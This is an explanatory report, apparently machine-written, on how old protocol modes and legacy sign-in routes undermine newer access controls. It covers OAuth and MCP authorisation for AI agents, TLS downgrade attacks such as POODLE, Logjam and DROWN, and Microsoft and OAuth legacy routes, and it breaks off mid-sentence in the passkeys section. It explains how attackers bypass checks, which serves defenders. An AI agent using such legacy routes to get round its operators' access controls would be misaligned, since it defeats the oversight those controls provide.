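# Backward compatibility and the security of AI agent access controls

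## How agents sign in to existing systems, and what a downgrade is

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through other software. To answer mail or book travel, an agent needs access to the systems that hold the mail and the bookings. Those systems control access through the organisation's identity infrastructure, which consists of the directories, sign-in services, tokens, keys and permission rules that establish who a caller is and what it may do. Most of this infrastructure is older than agents, and its designers built it for people at a screen and for programs that follow fixed instructions.

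Organisations are now adding agent controls, which are rules or mechanisms that limit, identify or record what an agent does in another system. Examples include a narrow permission and a requirement that a person confirm a payment before it goes out. Organisations usually keep older ways of accessing these systems for a time, because existing programs depend on them. In encryption protocols, keeping an old mode for old software sometimes let attackers bypass the new one.

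### One request, step by step

Suppose a user tells an assistant to move Tuesday's meeting to Thursday. One company runs the assistant and another runs the calendar, so the assistant needs permission to make the change.

The crude solution is for the user to give the application the calendar password. *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt, 2026) lists the problems with this: the application has to store the password, it gets far more access to the account than it needs, and the user can shut it out only by changing the password, which also shuts out every other application that uses it. The OAuth standard lets a user authorize one program to act in another service without sharing a password. Version 2.0 dates from October 2012. Version 2.1, still a draft in October 2026, consolidates later fixes and drops features that proved insecure.

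OAuth involves four parties: the user, the assistant's application (the "client"), the calendar service that holds the data, and a sign-in service (the "authorization server") that issues permissions. One company may run both the calendar and the sign-in service.

1. Registration. The application becomes known to the sign-in service and obtains an identifier. Typically a developer does this by hand on a website before any user turns up, though some services let programs register themselves. Registration also fixes the address to which the sign-in service may send the user back.
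2. Consent. The application opens the user's browser at the sign-in service. The user signs in there, so the password never reaches the assistant, and approves what the application requests. The request consists of scopes, labels that say which kinds of action a token permits. Google's calendar scopes range from viewing events to permanently deleting whole calendars. "View and edit events on all your calendars" is one that would let the assistant move the meeting.
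3. Code. The sign-in service sends the browser back to the application with a temporary code. The code does not yet open the calendar.
4. Token. The application trades the code for an access token, a credential, usually time-limited, that a program presents to prove it has permission. This exchange bypasses the browser, which keeps the token out of it. A one-time secret from the start of the process shows that the program redeeming the code is the one that asked for it.
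5. Call. The application sends the calendar service the change, with the token attached. The calendar service checks that the token is valid and that its scope covers edits, and moves the meeting.

The sign-in service applies its policy once, when it issues the token. In the design Hardt and colleagues describe, the calendar service can then simply validate the token on each call. The user in this example wanted one change, but the token permits edits to every event on every calendar until it expires. Google advises developers to choose the narrowest scope that works, but a scope covers a kind of action rather than a single task. The application may also receive a refresh token, which lets it get new access tokens without involving the user again. Anyone who holds an ordinary access token can use it. The draft recommends, but does not require, binding tokens to one sender.

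With a token of this kind, the calendar's operator can in principle tell which registered application is calling, for which user and with which scopes, but not whether a language model or a fixed routine chose the change, or whether the user had that change in mind. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which sets standards for sign-in systems, reports that in practice services often log an agent's call in a way that makes it indistinguishable from the user's own action. As a remedy, South proposes delegation, in which one party acts with authority granted by another and the token names both.

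OAuth also has a variant in which a program signs in as itself, without a user. It uses a service principal, a directory entry that represents a program the way a user account represents a person. The operator then sees the program but not any person it is acting for.

### Keys and borrowed sessions

A static key removes most of these steps. It is a long-lived secret, such as an API key, that works for whoever holds it. Someone creates it in the service's settings and pastes it into the agent's configuration, and the agent's software attaches it to every request. There is no consent screen and often no expiry date.

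What the operator learns from a key depends on what the key is tied to. Google Cloud's *Manage API keys* describes a standard key that links a request to a project for billing and quotas but identifies no principal (a person or program that can hold permissions), so the permission system has nobody to check. Such a key would not work for a private calendar. Google Cloud also has keys bound to a service account, which is an account for a program, and these do identify a principal. But the operator still cannot tell from the key whether the request came from the agent, an old script or a thief.

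Google's *API Key Management and Security*, a training page, warns that an active API key gives access to its services without further checks, and notes that keys have become a primary way to reach its language models. Google Cloud's *Best practices for managing API keys* recommends against using keys that carry authority in production for most services, and advises developers to plan a move to short-lived credentials. Google still offers these keys because they let developers start quickly.

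The agent can also use the user's session. After a person signs in to a website, the site goes on recognising that browser for hours or days. An agent that controls the browser can open the calendar page and drag the meeting to Thursday, with no registration, scope or token of its own. It can do whatever the user can do on the site. South cites OpenAI's Operator as an example and judges it nearly impossible to tell such an agent's actions from the user's. To the company running the calendar, the change appears to come from the user. A proposal called Web Bot Auth would have agent platforms cryptographically sign their web requests, which helps identify agents whose makers want them recognised.

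### The Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024, is the most widely used standard for connecting agents to tools and data. With a shared standard, developers don't have to write a separate connector between every assistant and every calendar, mailbox and database. MCP's documentation calls the AI application the host. The host contains one MCP client for each MCP server it connects to, and the server offers tools such as "list events" or "move event". A local server runs as a process on the user's machine and exchanges messages directly with the host. A remote server runs elsewhere and communicates over the web, so it needs the same protection as any other web service.

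The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (July 2026 version) makes authorisation optional. Remote servers that use it should follow an OAuth flow like the one above, while local servers should take credentials from their environment, which in practice can mean a static key in a settings file. The protocol began without any authentication requirement, and later versions added OAuth.

In the calendar example, MCP also adds a server between the assistant and the calendar. The assistant's token is valid only for the MCP server, which must not pass it on, so the server needs a second credential for the calendar. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the server both checks tokens from the agent and acts as an OAuth client to the service behind it. South noted in 2025 that MCP had not fully standardised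 the connection between the server and that service, and that developers often built their own solutions. Even if the assistant signs in to the MCP server securely, the server's credential for the calendar may therefore be insecure.

### Old software and many kinds of software

Backward compatibility is the ability of new software to keep working with older software. Under the OAuth 2.1 draft, for example, one sign-in service can serve both OAuth 2.0 and OAuth 2.1 clients, and its operator configures which rules apply to each client. Hardt and colleagues explain that this lets the operator move existing clients to the newer rules one at a time. The draft defines no message for either side to announce its version, so the client and the service do not negotiate which rules to use.

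Some research on agents uses "compatibility" in a different sense, to mean the ability of one standard to fit many different products. Yang, Bai and Lu (2026), in *Compatibility at a Cost*, counted 275 clauses in a 2025 version of the MCP specification and found that only 59, or 21.5%, were unconditional requirements. They attribute this to the variety of agents. For instance, a server whose list of tools changes should notify its clients, but a server with a fixed list has no use for the rule, so the specification recommends the notice but doesn't require it. Yang and colleagues argue that such optional clauses leave security gaps when developers skip them. Their argument doesn't depend on older software, because the same clauses would be optional even if MCP had no predecessor or earlier version.

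Sometimes both explanations apply. MCP's authorisation rules keep automatic client registration, in which a program registers itself with the sign-in service, for backward compatibility with sign-in services that do not support the newer method. Zhou and colleagues, however, attribute its popularity to there being too many desktop programs, coding tools and cloud agents to register by hand. A flaw in automatic registration is therefore weak evidence about how much supporting old software harms security, unless someone shows that the newer method was available and the old one was left enabled alongside it.

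### Three patterns behind one word

"Downgrade" has a narrow meaning and a broad one. *What's in a Downgrade?* (Alashwali and Rasmussen, 2018) uses the narrow one to classify fifteen attacks on the protocol that encrypts web traffic. In the typical case, an active attacker on the network interferes with the messages, and the two parties end up in a weaker mode than they prefer and support. MITRE's *Downgrade Attack*, an entry in a widely used catalogue of attackers' techniques, also covers an intruder who runs an old version of a program, which involves no negotiation between parties. MITRE's example is PowerShell, the Windows command tool. Versions from 5 onwards can record the content of the scripts they run, and an intruder may start an earlier version that cannot.

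The two cases need different fixes, and a third kind of failure fits neither description well. The classification below, including its use of the three names, is this report's own.

- A forced downgrade is an attack in which someone interferes with a connection so that two parties able to use a strong mode settle on a weak one. Everyday example: a courier tells each of two offices that the other has lost its lockbox, and both start sending postcards.
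- A legacy route is an older way in that still works and lacks the newer protection, so a caller avoids the protection by choosing it. Everyday example: a building puts badge readers on the front door and leaves the side door on its old key.
- A shared-component weakness is a flaw that arises because the old and new systems rely on the same keys, objects or permissions. Everyday example: a strong new house lock takes the same key as the flimsy lock on the shed, so anyone who takes the shed lock apart can cut a key to the house.

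In the last pattern, described in *One Bad Apple* (Jager, Paterson and Somorovsky, 2013), an encryption standard adds a stronger method but keeps a weaker one for older software, and both use the same key. An attacker who can exploit the weak method can then learn about messages that honest users encrypted only with the strong one. Jager and colleagues distinguish this from a forced downgrade. They argue that either party can stop a forced downgrade by refusing weak cryptography, but that refusing it doesn't protect a party here if the other side still accepts it. This distinction doesn't always hold, since Alashwali and Rasmussen note downgrades that succeed when only one side supports the weak option. The shared-key problem still has a different remedy, which is to use separate keys for the old and new methods.

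A fallback is a rule that makes a program try an older method when the newer one does not succeed. If an attacker positioned between the two parties makes the newer method fail, the result is a forced downgrade. The same rule leaves a legacy route open if the caller can reach the older method at any time. Using that route requires only a credential that the older method still accepts, and the caller need not be malicious.

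### The question in two parts

A legacy route undoes a newer agent control only if the control is in force and the route still works and reaches the same data or actions that the control protects. An MCP server that never had any authentication is unprotected, but it has not been downgraded.

The old systems' assumptions may fail when the caller is autonomous, even where an organisation has closed every old route. South gives the example of conventional software, which takes a click or a completed form as a clear sign of what the user wants, whereas an agent may have to work that out from a forwarded email thread. South nonetheless finds that existing OAuth works well for agents that act while the user is present and stay within one organisation's systems, and sees problems in work that crosses organisations or continues long after the user has left. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP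 2026-07-28*, written for the Agentic AI Foundation, is more optimistic. Tabata grants that OAuth deployments often assume short interactions, but points out that companies have run delegated and background jobs on them for years, and expects established principles to remain highly applicable. Both want to build on OAuth, but they disagree about how much is still missing once organisations apply it properly.

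No single kind of evidence answers either part.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol history | That old modes defeated newer protections, and by what mechanism | That agent systems contain the same mechanism |
| Theory | Which assumptions a system depends on, and how an agent could break them | How often that happens, or at what cost |
| Specifications | What conforming software must do, and which old methods remain permitted | What developers built, or whether anyone has abused an option |
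| Measurements and experiments | How common a weakness is in the systems tested, or whether an attack works under set conditions | The state of systems that researchers could not reach, or the harm done in ordinary use |
| Incident and vulnerability reports | That a failure occurred or a flaw existed, and sometimes the route involved | How frequent such cases are, since many never become public |
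| Adoption studies | How quickly newer methods spread while older ones still worked | What would have happened if the older ones had closed sooner |

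## The record of forced downgrades in encryption protocols

Most of what researchers know about forced downgrades comes from the protocol that encrypts web traffic. Netscape, an early browser company, designed it under the name SSL, with version 2.0 appearing in 1995 and 3.0 in 1996. Later versions are called TLS and run from 1.0 to 1.3, which dates from 2018. Browsers and websites never upgraded all at once, so each new version had to work alongside older ones for years.

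### How two programs agree on a version

A browser that connects to a website first sends a greeting with the newest protocol version it supports and a list of the combinations of cryptographic methods it accepts, known as ciphersuites. The server picks from what the browser offered and replies with its choice. The two then carry out a key exchange, which gives them a shared secret that they use to encrypt everything that follows.

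The two sides must exchange the greeting and the reply before they share a secret, so nothing protects these messages in transit. Someone who controls part of the network in between, such as the operator of a wireless hotspot, can read, change or discard them.

Suppose a client supports versions 3, 2 and 1 of a protocol, and a server supports 3 and 1. Normally they would use version 3. An attacker who knows how to break version 1 deletes 3 from the list of versions the client sends. The server then receives an offer of 2 and 1, and because it doesn't support 2, it chooses 1. Each side appears to the other to be running old software, which both are designed to accept, so the connection proceeds on version 1.

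*Downgrade Resilience in Key-Exchange Protocols* (Bhargavan, Brzuska and colleagues, 2016) defines this idea formally. The function Nego takes the two parties' settings and returns the mode they would reach if no attacker interfered. In the example, Nego({3, 2, 1}, {3, 1}) = 3. A session is downgraded if it completes with an honest partner in any other mode. A protocol resists downgrades if an attacker has almost no chance of causing one. The attacker may still be able to block the connection entirely, but a blocked session doesn't count as downgraded because it never completes.

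The definition also specifies which pairs of settings the protocol is supposed to protect. Bhargavan and colleagues need this limit because, if both parties enable an entirely insecure mode, no cryptographic method can stop an attacker from forcing them to use it.

The paper also proves a result that favours backward compatibility. If a protocol resists downgrades and meets some further conditions, weak modes do no harm to two parties that would never choose them without an attacker's interference. A server could then keep an old mode for old clients without putting its modern clients at risk. In the four cases below, the protocols or the programs that used them failed to meet those conditions.

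### SSL 2.0 alongside SSL 3.0

SSL 2.0 had the weakness in the example, though for ciphersuites rather than versions. *Analysis of the SSL 3.0 protocol* (Wagner and Schneier, 1997, revised from their 1996 paper) describes how an attacker could edit the list of ciphersuites in the greeting so that two parties who both preferred strong encryption would use "export" encryption without noticing. Software included these deliberately weakened settings alongside the full-strength ones because American export rules at the time restricted strong cryptography.

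SSL 3.0 added a check at the end of the negotiation. Each side computes a keyed checksum over the negotiation messages it sent and received, then sends the result to the other side. If someone has altered the list of ciphersuites, the checksums do not match and the connection ends.

This protected choices made within SSL 3.0, but not the choice between 3.0 and 2.0. SSL 2.0 was already the de facto standard on the web, and Wagner and Schneier expected new software to go on accepting it for a while. An attacker could rewrite a 3.0 greeting to look like a 2.0 greeting, and the connection would then use SSL 2.0, with its flaws.

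The cryptographer Paul Kocher designed a way to detect forced downgrades from SSL 3.0 to SSL 2.0 while still letting old software connect. In SSL 2.0, the client pads a secret with random bytes and encrypts it with the server's public key. Under Kocher's scheme, a client that also supports 3.0 uses a fixed pattern as the padding instead. If a server that supports 3.0 finds this pattern in a 2.0 connection, it refuses to continue, because both sides support 3.0 and should have used it. Old clients still send random bytes, so the server accepts their connections. The scheme protects a connection only if both the client and the server implement it. Wagner and Schneier point out that it also depends on SSL 2.0 having only one method of key exchange.

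Nobody seems to have measured how many servers were exposed in 1996. Wagner and Schneier worked from the specification and some sample code, and expected servers to stop accepting SSL 2.0 in the long term.

### POODLE: browsers that tried again

By 2014 the checksum also covered the version number, so an attacker could not simply edit it. The POODLE attack avoided the checksum by making connections fail.

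Some servers broke off the connection when a browser's greeting announced a newer protocol version, instead of answering with the newest version they had. To keep those sites working, browsers retried after a failed connection with older and older versions, down to SSL 3.0. Google's *This POODLE bites* (2014) notes that SSL 3.0 was nearly 18 years old and that nearly all browsers still supported it. In the accompanying technical advisory, *This POODLE Bites*, Möller, Duong and Kotowicz (2014) call these retries a "downgrade dance" and point out that a network glitch or an attacker can also trigger them.

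In the toy example, the attacker discards the greeting that offers version 3. The client retries with version 2 as its highest, and the server answers with version 1 because it doesn't support 2. The attacker has not edited any message in the connection that succeeds, so both sides compute matching checksums. The confirmation works as designed, but it covers only one connection attempt at a time, so it can't detect a downgrade that happens between attempts.

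POODLE then used a flaw in SSL 3.0 itself. The protocol fills out the last block of encrypted data with padding, but its integrity check does not cover that padding. An attacker could recover a login cookie by altering data and watching whether the server accepted it, which took an average of 256 requests per byte. The same method works on other credentials that browsers send with requests, such as OAuth access tokens.

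The advisory gives no figure for the share of servers that were vulnerable; Google wrote only that support for SSL 3.0 was "widespread". Möller and colleagues found no reasonable workaround within SSL 3.0, but disabling it in either the browser or the server stops the attack. They accepted that some operators could not disable it at once because they still had to reach old systems, and recommended that those operators use a signal that marks retries, described in the section on repairs below.

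### Logjam: leftover export keys

Because of export rules, the later versions SSL 3.0 and TLS 1.0 also offered a weakened form of Diffie-Hellman, a method by which two parties derive a shared secret from numbers they exchange in the open. The method relies on a large prime number, which the export form limited to 512 bits. The rules eventually lapsed, but many servers kept the option for backward compatibility.

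Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues showed in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (2019, first published in 2015) how to use the export form of Diffie-Hellman against browsers that would never request it. The attacker changes the browser's opening message so that it asks for this form. The server replies with a 512-bit prime and signs it. The attacker relabels the reply as ordinary Diffie-Hellman and passes it on. Because the signature is genuine, the browser accepts it and continues with a prime that is far too short to be secure.

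The relabelling works because the server signs the prime but not the name of the ciphersuite. Wagner and Schneier had criticised nearly the same omission almost two decades earlier in SSL 3.0, where the server signed its key-exchange numbers but not the method they belonged to. They thought a cautious program might notice the mismatch, but in 2015 many programs still accepted primes of any length.

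The attacker also has to break the short key while the browser is waiting. Adrian and colleagues found that 92% of the popular sites with the export option used one of two primes. They spent a week of computing on each prime and could then break an individual connection in a median of 70 seconds. Some programs wait that long, and the researchers found ways to keep certain browsers waiting.

Scans in March 2015 covered 539,000 encrypted sites among the million most popular domains, and 8.4% were vulnerable to the attack. Among all web servers with certificates that browsers trust, the share was 3.4%. The scans did not measure how many people were attacked.

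Browser makers and server operators could each fix the problem alone. Browser makers began to reject short primes, which protected their users even on sites that had changed nothing. Server operators could disable the export option, which protected visitors with old browsers.

### Why a later confirmation can fail

The checksum should have exposed Logjam, because the browser and the server had different records of the greetings. But the checksum's key comes from the key exchange, which the attacker has just broken, so the attacker can compute the checksum the browser expects.

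The same thing can happen in the toy example. After settling on version 1, the client and server check whether the list of versions the client offered matches the list the server received. The client offered 3, 2 and 1, but the server received only 2 and 1. If they protect the messages used for this check with a version 1 key, an attacker who can break version 1 quickly enough can rewrite them.

The confirmation can still be reliable in a weak mode. Wagner and Schneier concluded that the checksum in SSL 3.0 would remain secure with export ciphersuites, which had 40-bit encryption keys, because it used a separate and much longer secret. Recovering the short encryption key would not reveal that secret. Logjam, by contrast, weakened the exchange that produced the secret, which exposed everything derived from it.

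The alternative is to confirm the negotiation with something that the negotiated mode cannot weaken, such as a long-term signing key. In SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote computers, both parties sign all the messages that determine the mode. Bhargavan and colleagues prove that SSH resists downgrades if the signature methods are strong and the keys belong to honest parties. Their proof assumes that the server requires clients to log in with a cryptographic key. Their model doesn't cover the choice of login method, and they warn that an attacker might be able to push a client from key-based login to another method, such as a password.

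### DROWN: an old protocol on a shared key

Operators had a plausible reason to leave SSL 2.0 enabled long after it was known to be broken. CIO's *New TLS decryption attack affects one in three servers* explains that security professionals did not consider it a threat because modern browsers would never use it. For email, operators often assumed that bad encryption was better than none.

*DROWN* (Aviram, Schinzel and colleagues, 2016) showed that a server's support for SSL 2.0 could expose visitors whose browsers never used it. Many servers used the same RSA key, a common kind of public key, for SSL 2.0 and modern TLS. An attacker could record visitors' TLS connections to such a server, then open SSL 2.0 connections to it and use its responses to decrypt one of the recordings. In the general form of the attack, the attacker records about 1,000 TLS connections, opens about 40,000 SSL 2.0 connections,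 and can expect to decrypt one of the recordings. The researchers did the computation in under eight hours on rented machines for $440.

This general form is a shared-component weakness rather than a forced downgrade, because the browser and server complete their connection in the mode they prefer. The result that Bhargavan and colleagues proved in favour of compatibility does not apply here, because it requires the strong modes to stay secure while the weak ones are also running. When the modes shared a key, the strong ones did not stay secure.

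A faster form of the attack relied on bugs in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. It took under a minute, which is quick enough for an attacker to interfere with a live connection and force a modern browser to downgrade to the type of key exchange that the attack can break.

Internet-wide scans in early 2016 found that 17% of web servers with encryption still supported SSL 2.0, but 33% were vulnerable because many servers that had dropped SSL 2.0 shared a key with another server that still accepted it, often an email server. Among web servers with certificates that browsers trust, 22% were vulnerable. Aviram and colleagues also found that OpenSSL let clients use ciphersuites that the operator had disabled, so a non-standard client could still connect over SSL 2.0 to some servers where it appeared to be off.

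OpenSSL's developers responded to DROWN by making it impossible to configure a server in a vulnerable way. Every server that held a given key had to be repaired. Using separate keys for each protocol version would have helped, but there was no widely supported way to restrict a certificate to one version, and an active attacker could still misuse any other certificate with a matching name.

### Repairs and who has to install them

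*TLS Fallback Signaling Cipher Suite Value (SCSV) for Preventing Protocol Downgrade Attacks* (Moeller [also spelled Möller] and Langley, 2015) standardised the signal that the POODLE advisory recommended. When a browser retries with an older version, it adds a special value to its list of ciphersuites. If the server supports a newer version than the one offered, it must refuse the connection. In the toy example, the client's second attempt offers version 2 and carries the signal. The server supports version 3, so it refuses, and the attacker only makes the connection fail. The value doesn't stand for a real ciphersuite, and old servers that don't recognise it ignore it and proceed as before.

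The standard, RFC 7507, recommends that clients send the signal but does not require it. Moeller and Langley reasoned that while a new protocol version is first being introduced, falling back smoothly may be better than failing to connect. They also warned that if a site upgrades only some of its servers, a browser may fall back because of an old server and then be refused by an upgraded one. They advised installing the new software on every server with the newest protocol version turned off, then turning it on once the last old server was gone. A later standard has made RFC 7507 obsolete.

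TLS 1.3 addressed the problem on the server's side. In an early draft, the server signed the whole negotiation, which stopped most of the attacks on TLS 1.2. But browsers and servers would still support TLS 1.2, and Bhargavan and colleagues showed that an attacker could force them back to it and use the old attacks. They worked with the standard's designers to have the server announce its highest version inside a random number that it sends near the start of every connection. Packt's *TLS version 1.3* describes the final form, in which the server puts a marker in the last eight bytes of that number. If a browser offers TLS 1.3 but receives an older version and finds the marker, it can detect that someone has interfered.

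The marker is part of the server's random number. When TLS 1.2 and earlier versions use Diffie-Hellman methods, the server already signs this number with its long-term key, so changing the marker invalidates the signature even if another part of the connection is weak. Older browsers treat the marker as ordinary random bytes. The proof by Bhargavan and colleagues covers only connections that use Diffie-Hellman, and the protection works only if both sides implement it. A bug report to Mozilla describes a server that left the marker out when it negotiated TLS 1.0 or 1.1, although the standard requires it.

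| Repair | Who has to upgrade | Effect on old software |
|---|---|---|
| Kocher's pattern, against rollback to SSL 2.0 | Both sides | Still connects |
| Fallback signal, against forced retries | Both sides | Still connects |
| TLS 1.3 marker, against rollback to earlier versions | Both sides | Still connects |
| Disabling SSL 3.0, against POODLE | Either side | Loses access if it has nothing newer |
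| Refusing export-grade keys, against Logjam | Either side | Loses access if it has nothing stronger |
| Disabling SSL 2.0, against DROWN | Every server that uses the key | Loses access if it has nothing newer |

Signals that warn of a forced downgrade let old software keep working, but they protect a connection only after both ends have upgraded. Removing the old version from one end takes effect even if the other end hasn't upgraded, but software that still depends on that version can no longer connect.

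Operators have usually delayed removing obsolete methods. Bhargavan and colleagues reported in 2016 that about a quarter of web servers still supported export-grade ciphersuites, 16 years after their deprecation. Aviram and colleagues complain that vendors give up compatibility only once someone demonstrates a practical attack, and argue for removing obsolete methods when the first theoretical weaknesses appear. TLS 1.3 removed many of them, including the RSA key exchange that DROWN exploited, but this helps only connections that use TLS 1.3. The IETF (2026), which maintains the standard, included new requirements for TLS 1.2 software in its latest revision.

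### An outside attacker and a caller who chooses

In the rollback attacks, POODLE and Logjam, an outsider on the network interferes between two parties that would otherwise use the strong mode. The formal definition of downgrade security assumes this kind of interference, because it compares the outcome with what two honest parties would have chosen undisturbed. An AI agent that signs in with an old static key because the key is in its configuration has not been downgraded in that sense. The agent offered the old method and the service accepted it, as their settings prescribe. A protocol can therefore satisfy the definition and still let agents sign in with old keys.

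Some of these repairs apply better than others to agent access controls. The fallback signal relies on the client to mark its own retries, so it does not stop a client that prefers the old route or whose developer left the signal out. Closing the old route at the server works regardless of the caller's intentions. Of the four cases, DROWN most resembles an agent using a legacy route, because the attacker connects openly with an obsolete protocol that the server still accepts. But the attacker also needs recordings of other people's traffic, which an agent using an old key does not need.

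Some of MCP's compatibility rules tell clients to try an older method after a failure, so an attacker could in principle force an agent's connection to downgrade. The POODLE attack also required that the attacker could make the newer method fail, that the server accepted the older one, and that the older one had a flaw worth exploiting. Showing that an agent protocol has the same weakness requires showing that all of these conditions hold for that protocol.

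## The record of old sign-in routes left open in identity systems

Sign-in systems have long had legacy routes, which a caller can use without interfering with anyone else's connection. The four cases below, none of which involves an agent, come from hosted email, a cloud directory, OAuth and website logins, where researchers and operators have had years to see what happens when an old route stays open.

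### Password-only sign-in to Microsoft's email service

For years, programs could connect to Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email service, using basic authentication. Microsoft's *Deprecation of Basic authentication in Exchange Online* explains that programs using this method send a username and password with every request and often store both on the device. With the newer method, OAuth, the user signs in on a Microsoft page that can require a second factor, such as a code from a phone.

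Basic authentication has no step for requesting a second-factor code. Microsoft writes that enforcing a second factor is "not simple or in some cases, possible" while basic authentication remains enabled. Even if an organisation required a second factor for every browser sign-in, someone with a stolen password could still open the user's mailbox through an older mail protocol.

Microsoft kept basic authentication for software that depended on it. In September 2022, a month before the main shutdown began, Microsoft (2022) noted that many mobile devices still used it. Administrators' scripts and other companies' applications also used it, and Outlook 2007 and 2010 could not use anything newer. Programs that used the mail protocols POP and IMAP could not switch to OAuth until 2020, when Exchange Online began supporting it for those protocols. Other devices still used basic authentication only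 because nobody had changed their settings. Some organisations had a policy that controlled how employees' iPhones connected to email, and if no administrator had edited it since 9 November 2021, it still specified basic authentication. Saving any change to the policy updated this setting.

Microsoft's notice cites the risk that attackers can capture these passwords more easily and reuse them elsewhere. It does not give the share of password attacks that came through basic authentication or compare the number of compromised accounts before and after the shutdown.

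Microsoft first planned to retire several of the affected protocols on 13 October 2020, but the shutdown took longer. In early 2021 it began turning basic authentication off for customers with no recorded use of it, and on 1 October 2022 it began doing so for the rest. handsontek's *Basic Authentication Deprecation in Exchange Online* (2022), a copy of Microsoft's notice from that May, explains that the company would pick customers at random and give each one seven days' warning. Microsoft also let customers exempt individual protocols until the end of the year. It ended these exemptions in early 2023, and now neither customers nor Microsoft's support staff can turn basic authentication back on for those protocols.

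The main exception is SMTP AUTH, which office printers and business applications use to send email. Microsoft turned it off in 2022 only for customers who weren't using it. Microsoft's *Exchange Online to retire Basic auth for Client Submission (SMTP AUTH)* (2024) scheduled the end of password-only sending for September 2025. The company later moved the date to March and April 2026. Neowin's *Microsoft has an update on Exchange Online Basic Auth removal* reports that Microsoft told customers to "expect no further delays beyond this date".

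Microsoft has again delayed the removal of basic authentication for SMTP AUTH. Its *Updated Exchange Online SMTP AUTH Basic Authentication Deprecation Timeline* (2026) leaves the method unchanged until the end of December 2026, when Microsoft will turn it off by default for existing customers. Administrators will still be able to turn it back on, and Microsoft will announce a final removal date in the second half of 2027. fromIT's *Keep scan to email working when Microsoft switches off basic SMTP*, a guide for small businesses, still gave the December date on 3 December 2026. According to Neowin, Microsoft has also extended basic authentication for High Volume Email, its bulk-sending service, to 2028.

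These exceptions expose less than the original arrangement did, because SMTP can send mail but cannot read a mailbox, but they have lasted far longer. Microsoft closed the routes into mailboxes about two years after its first deadline. More than six years after that deadline, it still has no final date for closing the one that printers use.

### An old interface in Microsoft Entra ID

Entra ID is the directory and sign-in service behind Microsoft 365 and Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. Programs can manage an organisation's directory through the Microsoft Graph interface or its predecessor, Azure AD Graph. *One Token to rule them all* (Mollema, 2025) reported that until July 2025 an attacker could have used the older interface to take over nearly any organisation's Entra ID directory.

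The attack depended on "actor tokens", which Microsoft's services use with each other when acting for a user, as when Exchange creates certain groups. For the 24 hours a token lasts, its holder can act as anyone in the organisation and nobody can revoke it. Mollema found that Azure AD Graph did not properly check which organisation a token came from, so a token from Mollema's test organisation also worked in other organisations, even for acting as their most powerful administrators.

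Customers could not protect themselves. Many use Conditional Access, a set of rules about who may sign in, from where and on which device, but actor tokens bypassed those rules. Issuing the tokens left no log entry. Microsoft Graph logs the requests it receives, but the older interface did not, so an attacker could have read user details, permissions and device recovery keys without leaving a record. Changes to the directory usually did create an audit entry, but anyone who didn't know what to look for would have taken it for the work of a real administrator.

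MITRE's *CVE-2025-55241* (2025), the flaw's entry in the public register of vulnerabilities, rates its potential harm 10 out of 10 on the standard severity scale. There is no evidence of actual harm, and Mollema reports that Microsoft found no sign of abuse in its internal records. Customers could search their audit logs for suspicious changes, but they had no record of reads.

Microsoft fixed the flaw worldwide on 17 July 2025, three days after Mollema reported it. In August it also stopped applications from using customer-added credentials to obtain actor tokens for Azure AD Graph. In a September notice quoted by SecurityWeek, Microsoft told customers they did not need to do anything. Microsoft could act this fast because it ran both the services that used the tokens and the interface that accepted them. The email shutdown took years partly because the old software belonged to customers.

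The missing check was an ordinary programming error that a new interface could also contain. The system's age matters more for the error's effects and repair. Mollema argues that the error had such a large effect and left so little trace only because actor tokens lacked almost every normal safeguard. After the repair, Microsoft's own services could still use these tokens. Microsoft wrote in July 2025 about removing such practices, but Mollema complains that it has not disclosed how many services still depend on them.

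### An optional protection in OAuth

The one-time secret in the calendar example is part of a protection called PKCE (Proof Key for Code Exchange), which lets the sign-in service confirm that the program redeeming a temporary code is the one that asked for it. The client generates a secret and sends a scrambled version with its first request. When it later exchanges the code for an access token, it sends the secret itself, and the service checks that the two match. PKCE was an addition to OAuth, originally for apps installed on a user's device, and some services support it without requiring it.

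*Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security* (Lodderstedt, Bradley and colleagues, 2025), the IETF guidance also known as RFC 9700, describes how this option can undo the protection. Some services check for the secret only if the first request included the scrambled version. An attacker can start a sign-in, leave the scrambled version out, and receive a code that isn't tied to any secret. If the attacker then gets another user's client to redeem that code, the client presents its secret as usual, but the service has nothing to compare it with, so it issues a token without checking. The user's client ends up connected to the attacker's data instead of the user's own.

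A client is safe from the attack if it properly checks "state", an older OAuth safeguard. This random value lets the client recognise a reply to a request it never made. However, the guidance lets clients omit "state" and rely on PKCE for the same purpose, and Lodderstedt and colleagues observe that many clients do not use or check "state" properly. They therefore make the sign-in service responsible for preventing the attack.

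The fix still lets old clients sign in. In the attack, the service receives a secret at the end of a sign-in that began without one, which never happens when an honest client uses PKCE. The service must now refuse any request with this mismatch. Clients that have never used PKCE send no secret at either stage, so they are unaffected where the service allows them. A service that requires PKCE from every client is protected automatically. In Kocher's scheme for SSL, newer clients similarly left a sign that let the server recognise a downgrade.

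The guidance is stricter about another old part of OAuth, in which the application collects the user's password and exchanges it for a token. Lodderstedt and colleagues ban this method, partly because it was not designed to work with a second factor. It shares that weakness with basic authentication, which Microsoft replaced with OAuth. An organisation that has moved to OAuth therefore still needs to check which parts of the standard its sign-in service accepts.

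RFC 9700 sets out the conditions for the PKCE attack but does not report incidents or count the services exposed to it. A service's exposure can depend on its settings. Oracle, for instance, lists a "Strict PKCE" flag among the defences for its Access Manager product, but the flag has to be enabled. RFC 9700 acknowledges that following its advice "may break interoperability" with existing systems, but still recommends upgrading as soon as feasible.

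PKCE downgrades share features with two patterns in this report, legacy routes and forced downgrades. The attacker changes only a request from their own device, as a caller on a legacy route would. But the victim's client asked for the protection and did not get it, as in a forced downgrade.

### Passkeys with weaker methods beside them

A passkey is a pair of cryptographic keys that replaces a password. The private key stays in the user's device or password manager, and the website holds the matching public key. When the user signs in, the device uses the private key to sign a random challenge from the site. The signature is tied to the site's web address, so a fake login page at a different address can't get a signature that works on the real site. Passkeys use standards from the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that earlier produced a standard for USB security keys, which people use as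 a second factor after a password.

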